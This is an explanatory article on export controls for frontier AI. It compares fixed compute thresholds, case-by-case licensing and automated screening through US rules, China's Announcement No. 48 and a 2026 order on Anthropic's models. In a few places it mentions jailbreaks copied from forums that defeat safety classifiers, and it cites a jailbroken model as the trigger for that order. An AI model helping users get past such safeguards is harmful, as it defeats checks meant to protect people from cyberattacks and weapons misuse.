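# Export controls on frontier AI: fixed boundaries, case-by-case decisions and automated screening

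## How export law reaches an AI system

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The hard cases mostly concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) gives the example of image recognition, where the same methods can describe a painting to a blind person, read a medical scan or pick out a target for a weapon. Many kinds of advanced AI, perhaps most, are dual-use. Because the same item can be both useful and dangerous, a government cannot simply ban the dangerous items. It has to find some property of the item, the buyer or the use that separates the exports it wants to block from the ones it wants to allow.

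### The 2018 Act and its unfinished list

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress gave those regulations a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on 13 August 2018. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), the Act mostly wrote existing BIS policy into law, but it also requires the government to run a standing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that the stricter existing controls do not yet cover.

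Congress never defined "emerging" or "foundational", as Covington's *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018) pointed out. The U.S. Code sets out a procedure instead. Officials must weigh how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the US, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Commerce then sets the level of control. It must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, which includes China because arms embargoes count.

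Commerce can do this by publishing a regulation. It can also impose an "interim control" by telling a single person that a licence is now required. This second power, which the statute grants in a short parenthesis, later became one of the two legal grounds for the June 2026 order against two models made by the AI developer Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started on its new duty with a public consultation on 19 November 2018. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed fourteen broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The artificial intelligence category had eleven entries, including deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing, "AI cloud technologies" and AI chipsets. These covered almost the whole field, and BIS asked for criteria to narrow it down. After requests for more time, BIS moved the deadline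 for comments from 19 December to 10 January 2019.

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened a second consultation on 27 August 2020 with *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). The bureau gave chipmaking equipment, lasers and sensors as possible examples of foundational technology. It also asked for examples of controls that depend on the end use or the end user, either instead of controls on the technology or in addition to them. In the same year, Microsoft and OpenAI proposed to the government that software could do much of the screening.

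The lists were delayed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reported that a congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had criticised Commerce for failing to carry out the 2018 law.

### When an export needs a licence

An exporter first asks whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has jurisdiction over the item. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and many foreign products that contain controlled American parts, usually when those parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. It also covers some goods with no American parts, which can include chips made in Taiwan, because a foreign factory made them with specified US technology or equipment.

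Published information and software mostly fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). So do the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the EAR applies to it again.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. The exporter checks the Commerce Control List to find out whether a licence is required. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, in which the first digit gives a broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Items that are subject to the rules but not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and need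 a licence only in narrower circumstances. BIS also has a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, which it uses to control items while it decides where they belong.

Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of the customer or the purpose, under what are called end-user and end-use controls. According to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the 2018 Act lets the bureau list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and restrict exports to them. The best-known result is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions. Checking a customer's name against the list can miss a listed company that buys through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies in which listed entities hold at least half the shares. It then suspended the extension, currently until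 10 January 2027.

BIS can also act on one company at a time by sending an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a specific export.

If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who works there, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though the technology or code has not left the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. It does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot easily read. The rule matters to American universities because foreign nationals made up 72 per cent of full-time graduate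 students in computer and information sciences, according to a 2021 report cited by Brookings.

### Chips, weights, hosted access and know-how

No single entry on the control list covers "an AI system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking equipment separately, and reached very different conclusions about whether controls would work for each. With a frontier model, four things can cross a border.

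**Chips** suit the old export law best because someone has to ship them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its controls on advanced chips in stages since October 2022, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. But a company can use chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data centre in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

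**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, and because they are stored as a file, a thief or a customer can copy them. BIS first gave them a classification number, 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Officials had orders by May of that year not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and the November 2026 rule removed the number from the list. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has no control over the weights after that.

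**Hosted access** is the use of a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's computers. Most people use the strongest American models this way. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Whether that counts as an export is in dispute. BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it does not, but Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Hosted access differs from renting chips because customers who rent chips can train their own models on them, while customers of a hosted model get only its answers.

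The regulations use the word "technology" for know-how, meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A laboratory's secret training recipe could qualify, and so could an engineer's spoken explanation of it, since the Bureau of Industry and Security counts spoken exchanges as a release. The definition also contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, so it was not written with chatbots in mind.

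### Three ways of deciding

Whichever of the four is leaving, somebody or something has to decide whether it may go.

A **fixed boundary** is a rule written in advance that controls an item by a stated property. The property might be a chip's performance, the country of destination, or a model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (measured in FLOP). Officials decide once, when they write the rule, and the exporter then checks each export against it and complies.

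Under **case-by-case review**, officials decide on one model, customer or transaction at a time. They usually grant or refuse a licence, and for technologies that fall under the 2018 Act they must consider what the intelligence agencies know about the proposed export. They can also issue an individual order, which involves far less process. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter to Anthropic and had not needed to.

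**Automated screening** means that software decides, or helps to decide, whether a user, use or item is permitted. The phrase covers three quite different activities:

- *Transaction screening* is the automated checking of items and parties against control lists before an export.
- *In-product screening* consists of checks built into the technology that run while somebody uses it. Identity checks are one example. Another is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous.
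- *Capability evaluation* means testing what a model can do, in order to judge whether it is safe to export.

American export law already allows some automated screening. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a company that offers certain encryption software for download must take precautions against unauthorised transfers, including checking the internet address of most foreign systems that request a copy to confirm that it does not belong to a foreign government. The company may do this "through automated means or human intervention". The check is crude, because a civil servant using a private email account and a home connection would pass it, but each recipient must also declare that the software is not for government use.

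In practice governments combine these methods. The November 2026 rule on data centres sets a fixed boundary by requiring a licence above 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS then reviews the licence applications case by case. A data centre with thousands of customers will presumably use software to find those with a Chinese parent company.

### A student in Ohio

Suppose a Chinese citizen is studying for a doctorate in Ohio on a student visa. She pastes the code for a water-treatment plant's valve controller into a US company's hosted model and asks why the controller freezes at certain sensor readings. A good answer would help anyone who maintains such a plant, but an attacker could also use it to learn which readings to fake.

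If the servers are in the United States, as the student is, nothing is shipped abroad. Any export here would be a deemed export to China.

Under a fixed boundary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides in advance which uses of a model need a licence. For example, a rule might require one whenever a Chinese national uses a model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The company would check the model's training compute and the user's citizenship when she opened an account, and would refuse a Chinese national access to a model above the threshold, whatever she planned to ask. If the rule depended on location instead of citizenship, she could use the model from within the United States, as could any other foreign national there. If the model fell just below the compute threshold, the company would not have to check its users at all, even if the model were very good at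 finding flaws in valve controllers.

With case-by-case review, the company applies for a licence that names the foreign student or her university, the model and the purpose. Officials at BIS and other departments can ask who funds her laboratory, which plant the code comes from, and whether she has ties to a military institute, and they can attach conditions to the licence. Because they decide before she gets access, they can judge only her description of the work. Such a review seems impractical for every foreign student with a question, which is one reason officials might prefer to rule on a whole model at once. Commerce did so in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States, could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts. A foreign student in Ohio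 would have lost access that day, and so would her American supervisor, because Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from the others and switched the models off for everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

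Automated screening would apply to the student at several points. Months before release, the developer or a government laboratory runs a capability evaluation to test whether the model can discover and exploit flaws in industrial control systems. If it can, the developer might hold the model back or release it with tighter safeguards. The student plays no part in that decision. When she signs up, transaction screening compares her name and university with the control lists, and she passes if neither is listed. In-product screening begins with her question. Moments before an answer appears, a safety classifier checks her code and request and allows or blocks the reply, and it repeats this for every message. It might allow an explanation of why the controller freezes but block a script that triggers the fault from outside the plant.

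At that point the provider's software decides, within limits that people at the company or at BIS have set. It has her actual request, which neither the rule-writers nor the licensing officers ever had, but much less information about her than a licensing officer could find out. An engineer trying to fix a plant and a saboteur studying the same plant might paste in identical code.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

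- **August 2018:** The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
- **November 2018:** BIS consults the public on emerging technologies, AI among them.
- **August 2020:** BIS consults on foundational technologies.
- **October 2022:** BIS begins a series of controls on advanced chips for China.
- **January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule puts model weights on the control list; in May the new administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
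- **June 2026:** Commerce orders Anthropic on the 12th to obtain licences for its Fable and Mythos models, and lifts the order on the 30th, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **October 2026:** China publishes draft controls of its own.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights.

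## The case for fixed boundaries

Supporters of fixed boundaries want companies to be able to work out for themselves, before signing a contract, whether they may export. China's commerce ministry made this argument for the AI controls it proposed in October 2026. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson told reporters that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which show companies where the limits are and make the policy easier to carry out. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, added that companies with clear numbers no longer need to guess what regulators want. Officials can also spend their limited time on the exports that carry real risk.

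Advance notice matters to AI developers because they choose a model's size months before release. If the law sets a threshold, a developer can stay under it or apply for a licence while the model is still training. Without a threshold, the developer may find out about officials' objections only after release, when customers already depend on the model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

Supporters also expect fixed boundaries to treat companies equally. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same for Google as for a start-up with no lobbyists. Officials who decide each case separately can favour a company that employs their former colleagues, or punish one that has criticised the government, and outsiders will struggle to tell either from an honest judgement.

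Officials can also apply a rule based on the model or its destination without predicting what the buyer will do. A university laboratory in Chengdu may want a model for drug design today and share it with a military institute next year. The seller cannot foresee that, a licensing officer probably cannot either, and the laboratory itself may not know yet. The rule also blocks the drug research, a loss its supporters accept.

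Finally, a numerical limit makes a breach easier to prove. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine an American exporter without showing that the exporter meant to break the rules, though a criminal conviction requires proof that it acted wilfully. If the law forbids sending a model above a certain size to a certain country without a licence, investigators have to establish the size, the destination and the missing licence. Under a ban on exporting "dangerous" models, each side would hire experts to argue about what is dangerous.

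These arguments are most persuasive for exports on the permitted side of the boundary. For exports on the other side, the exporter usually has to apply for a licence, and an official then uses the same discretion that the boundary was supposed to limit.

### Geospatial software, 2020

An early American attempt to draw such a line around AI software concerned satellite and aerial pictures. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model common in image recognition, to analyse such pictures or "point clouds", which are digital models of a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

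1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and so collecting examples of what she is looking for and of what she is not;
2. adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

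For instance, an analyst might click on some lorries in one picture and have the software look for lorries in thousands of others. An engineer at the company selling the software could probably check it against the four conditions in an afternoon. If the product did not meet one of them, perhaps because users typed commands instead of clicking on a picture, this control did not apply. The bureau had narrowed its target a great deal since the 2018 consultation, which listed all of "computer vision" as a candidate for control.

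The rule gave exporters little of the advance notice that supporters of fixed boundaries value. It took effect on 6 January 2020, the day the bureau published it, and the public could comment only afterwards, until 6 March. Officials reviewed licence applications case by case, and the only exception to the licence requirement was for the US government's own shipments.

The bureau had used its temporary 0Y521 category, in which a classification lasts for one year. To extend it, the government has to propose the same control to an international body. Here it chose the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries agree on common export lists. Another advantage of a written rule is that other governments can adopt its definition, which they can hardly do with an American official's judgement about a particular customer. The United States had reason to ask them to, because as long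 as it alone had the control, a foreign company that had developed similar software without American technology could sell it freely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control for a year in January 2021, after the government had submitted its proposal. The bureau extended it for another year in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which brought the control to the normal limit of three years. Any further extension required the bureau's head to determine that it was in the interest of national security or foreign policy. If the bureau neither extends such a control nor gives the item a permanent entry on the control list, the item is classified as EAR99, the residual class.

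### The ENFORCE Act, 2024

Four years later, some members of Congress tried to define dangerous AI by what it can do. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) in May 2024 with colleagues from both parties. They wanted to give the Commerce Department clear authority over exports of AI systems. The committee approved the bill that month, but Congress did not pass it.

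The bill applied to "covered" AI systems, meaning those that performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. These tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A system that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards, since a user might get past them.

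Critics objected that this definition could cover most advanced AI. A model that is good at programming can usually find bugs, and with some further training it can find those useful to an attacker. A model that teaches chemistry well can also give information useful to a poisoner. Because the definition included the phrase "could foreseeably be modified", a developer would have had trouble naming any strong general-purpose model that was clearly outside it.

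Supporters of the approach can reply that governments worry about capability, and that model size is only a proxy for it. A small model trained on biological data might help to design a pathogen without coming near any compute threshold. The bill also gave Commerce the power to impose controls without requiring a licence for every covered system, so officials could have used that power narrowly.

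But then exporters would have depended on how officials chose to use it. A company could not have determined from the statute whether the controls applied to its model, and it could not have known before training whether the model would be good at finding software flaws. Congress would have written the definition in advance, but the definition offered few of the benefits people expect from a fixed boundary, because those require the law to name something the exporter can measure.

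### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

Training compute is such a property, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted it in January 2025. Under the new classification 4E091, a developer needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report their training runs to the government.

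The bureau exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Stopping a customer from buying a model achieves little if a better one is free to download. The second exemption would have raised the boundary as open models improved, without a new rule each time.

This moving line kept the control from becoming absurd, but a developer could no longer tell from its own training records alone whether its model was covered. It also had to know how the model compared with somebody else's. The United States also no longer fully controlled the position of the line. If a Chinese company released the weights of a very strong model, American controls on weaker closed models would no longer apply.

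The rule also sorted countries into what are usually called tiers. Mince (2025) explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that it created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. The exceptions were most generous for the United States and eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in those countries could also receive controlled weights without an individual licence. Most countries were in a middle tier, which limited how many advanced chips they could import. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier.

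The rule therefore treated companies equally only within a tier. Spain was in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one, although both belong to the European Union and NATO. A Portuguese company could tell exactly how the rule treated it but could not change that treatment. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the rule on this ground and contrasts its sorting of destinations with China's technical standards, which the commentary describes as objective and non-discriminatory.

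According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies until 15 May to comply, and a full year for a few provisions. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start building compliance procedures at once. The law firm expected the concerns behind the rule to continue to motivate the incoming Trump administration.

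The new administration dropped the rule just before the compliance date and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Any company that had followed Gibson Dunn's sensible advice had spent four months preparing for requirements that never took effect. A published threshold lets a company plan only for as long as the government keeps it.

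### Working out which side a model is on

A developer can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the figure reported by Meta, its developer.

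Now take a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active:

| Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | under 10²⁶ |
| 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |

The model crosses the boundary at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer can calculate this before training starts. If it wants to avoid the licence requirement, it can stop at 16 trillion tokens and accept a slightly weaker model.

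The two models in the table would be nearly identical. Training one on 13 per cent more text would hardly make it more dangerous, yet only that model's weights would need an export licence. Supporters can answer that every numerical limit has this defect. People do not become wiser on their eighteenth birthday, but a voting age is easier to administer than a test of wisdom. This answer is reasonable as long as training compute is a fairly good measure of danger over its whole range, but developers have found ways to improve a model without adding much compute.

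The formula counts only active parameters. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a model can be enormous as a file and still need fairly little compute to train. For example, if a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute is 9 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the threshold.

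An investigator who distrusts the company's figures can also check them against its chip purchases and electricity use. Nvidia's H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a big training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations. A company that claimed to have stayed far below the threshold would have to explain its chip purchases and electricity bills for those months. This rough evidence can expose a large lie, but it could not show whether a model at 9 × 10²⁵ was really below the threshold.

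### What the developers wanted

The companies most affected by the Diffusion Rule argued mainly about chips and countries, and much less about the threshold for weights.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, rejected the entire rule. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out. He complained that the government had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the controls would cover technology already found in gaming computers. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American companies without making the country safer.

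Microsoft had a more limited complaint. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the rule put important partners such as Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel in the middle tier, where customers worried about whether they could rely on American supply. He warned that they might turn to China instead. He asked the administration to remove the caps on chip numbers but keep the security standards for data centres. Those standards are also rules written in advance, so Microsoft was objecting to particular limits, not to fixed boundaries in general.

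In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI recommended keeping the three tiers but moving more countries into the top one if they committed to "democratic" principles for AI. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would have stayed in the bottom tier. This would have made the boundary less mechanical, because someone would have had to judge whether a country was keeping its commitment.

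Anthropic supported the rule more strongly than the other three companies. In its submission to the Commerce Department in April 2025, it backed the controls and asked for some of them to be stricter. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place a series of orders that each stayed below the existing limit. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments, and it asked for more money for enforcement.

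Anthropic mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Each company's argument matched its commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells abroad, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with developers who would like more of it. That doesn't make either of them wrong. For example, Anthropic's worry about split orders applies to any exemption that depends on the size of a purchase.

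### China's Announcement No. 48

China drew up its own written boundary after deciding one case individually. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated the deal and prohibited it in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, considers this case an important push towards the new controls. With these controls in place, founders with a similar plan could read beforehand which technologies the state regards as core assets.

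The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published Announcement No. 48 jointly with the science ministry on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

For the core technology of large models, Rong reports three tests. Meeting any one of them is enough to make the technology restricted:

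- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability at the leading level worldwide, which means a place in the top ten.

The compute test uses the same number as the abandoned American rule. The parameter test catches different models, including the mixture-of-experts example above, which has 2 trillion parameters but falls far short on compute. A developer can easily check both from its own records, but it can't check the top-ten test that way, because the ranking depends on which benchmark the officials use and on what competitors release next month. The top-ten test does have the advantage of dropping older models as better ones appear, which fits the ministry's promise to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

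According to Rong, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it meets the capability test because it ranks in the top ten. However, DeepSeek has published its weights, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The exemption also covers the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

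Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use ERNIE 5.0. If it sends questions to the model over the internet, Baidu needs no export licence, because the controls exclude hosted access, according to the ministry as quoted by CCTV News. If the bank wants a copy of the full model on its own servers, Baidu has to apply for a licence. If Baidu puts the model on servers it owns in Indonesia, it may qualify for an automatic licence. According to the spokesperson, the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Commerce took a much wider view of exports in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

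The draft's controls depend on training data as well as model size. Regardless of parameter count, it would prohibit the export of a model trained on China's "core data", the category the state considers most vital to national security, and restrict the export of one trained on "important data". It also sets numerical tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Agent technology would be restricted if, for instance, it can split a task into at least 20 subtasks with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Unlike a parameter count, these percentages depend on which tasks are tested. An agent might succeed at 95 per cent of office errands and 60 per cent of laboratory work. Without an agreed test, the company and the ministry could both measure honestly and get different results.

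The draft moves agent technology above the performance limits from the restricted to the prohibited group if it serves mainly defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. To apply this rule, officials would have to decide what the technology is mainly for, which is the kind of judgement a fixed boundary is supposed to spare them.

These limits were a draft, open for comment until 15 November 2026, but the announcement also required companies, from the day it was published, to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The Ministry of Commerce applies this requirement to sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad and changes of ownership that put it under foreign control, which would cover a deal like the one for Manus. Companies must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. They must also register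 exports already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the registration scheme is an early test of the claim that companies can tell without help where the boundary lies. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. However, the report comes from a commentary written to defend the policy, and it concerns two large companies with plenty of lawyers. The same commentary says companies that had raised concerns in discussions of the draft now cared more about whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

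The ministry also says that its list is not aimed at any particular country, but it promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. It may therefore treat an Indonesian bank and a German bank differently when they request the same model, depending on whether their governments are members.

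## The case for deciding model by model

Supporters of case-by-case review want officials to judge each model individually, which written thresholds are meant to make unnecessary. They argue that an official cannot tell from a model's training compute who wants the model, how good its safeguards are, or what attackers have recently learned to do with it.

A compute threshold treats two models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations alike, even if one developer's safety classifiers reliably block requests for working cyberattacks and the other's fail against a prompt that anybody can copy from a forum. An official who has seen test results can let the first model go abroad and hold back the second until its developer fixes the problem. The danger can also change after release. A newly published jailbreak doesn't change a model's size or customers, so a rule based only on those properties gives officials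 no reason to act.

Case-by-case decisions also let officials use evidence they cannot publish. Suppose an informant reports that a medical software company in Shenzhen is passing its purchases to a weapons institute. Adding the company to the public Entity List would warn it and might expose the informant. A licensing officer can instead refuse the exporter's application and give only a general reason. If the dispute reaches a court, *Part 756*, BIS's regulation on appeals and judicial review, allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the exporter.

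An approval can also come with conditions. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for some advanced chips bound for China, on terms set out in the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips match the application's description. The applicant must also list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, including users whose parent company is headquartered there.

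Deciding model by model can also be fast. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that, according to Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the government took no more than two hours in June 2026 to impose export controls on Anthropic after the company declined to withdraw a jailbroken model. No published rule covered that situation. The AI Diffusion Rule had dealt with the export of weights, and Anthropic had not exported its weights.

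### From application to appeal

An ordinary licence takes much longer than two hours. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on licence applications, gives officials 90 days to decide or to pass the matter to the President. The time limits for the separate stages add up to exactly that:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
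| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They look at the item and its intended use, and BIS also considers how reliable each party is and what the intelligence agencies know. A department that recommends denial has to give reasons and cite the legal basis for them. If a department doesn't respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. The clock stops in several situations, such as while the applicant answers questions or officials abroad check that the customer is genuine.

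How hard it is to get a licence depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for the item. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under what BIS calls "case-by-case" review, a narrower sense of the term than the one used here, officials start with no presumption either way. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported that BIS had moved Nvidia's H200 chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The chip still needed a licence after the change.

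If BIS intends to refuse an application, it has to tell the applicant in writing within five days of the decision. The notice gives the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as national security allows, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official the applicant can talk to. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day.

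A licence covers only the items, parties and uses named in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

An exporter who loses has 45 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. He may refuse a hearing, and his decision is final within the department. The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. This may be tolerable for a company selling machine tools, but an AI developer whose model will be out of date in six months could gain very little from winning its appeal.

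### "Is informed" letters

Even this procedure begins only once an export needs a licence. BIS normally creates that requirement by publishing an amendment to the regulations that applies to every exporter. Several sections of the regulations also let it impose the requirement by notifying exporters individually. A typical clause, on certain cameras and optical sensors in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), lets BIS do so "either individually by specific notice or through amendment" of the regulations if it finds an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach the wrong users.

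BIS gives specific notice through an "is informed" letter. According to its guidance to industry (BIS, 2024), each letter states which items or activities now need a licence, how the bureau will review applications, and how to apply. A recipient who ignores the letter faces the same civil and criminal penalties as someone who breaks a published rule. But the letter binds only its recipient, so if BIS writes to one of two companies that sell equivalent products, the other may keep selling as before.

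BIS sometimes publishes a rule without consulting the public first, as it did for geospatial software in 2020. But competitors, customers and Congress can at least read what the government has decided. When officials send a letter instead, they avoid that scrutiny and don't have to write a definition that fits companies they haven't thought about.

BIS often imposes a requirement by letter before writing it into a rule. It wrote to chip companies in 2022 ahead of its October controls on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). In April 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced new licence requirements on chips for China, including Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. BIS had apparently imposed these requirements by letter too, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. So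 a company that designs a product to fall just inside a fixed boundary can still receive a letter.

The letter to Anthropic went much further than letters about chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that those letters usually concern particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world.

### How many cases BIS can handle

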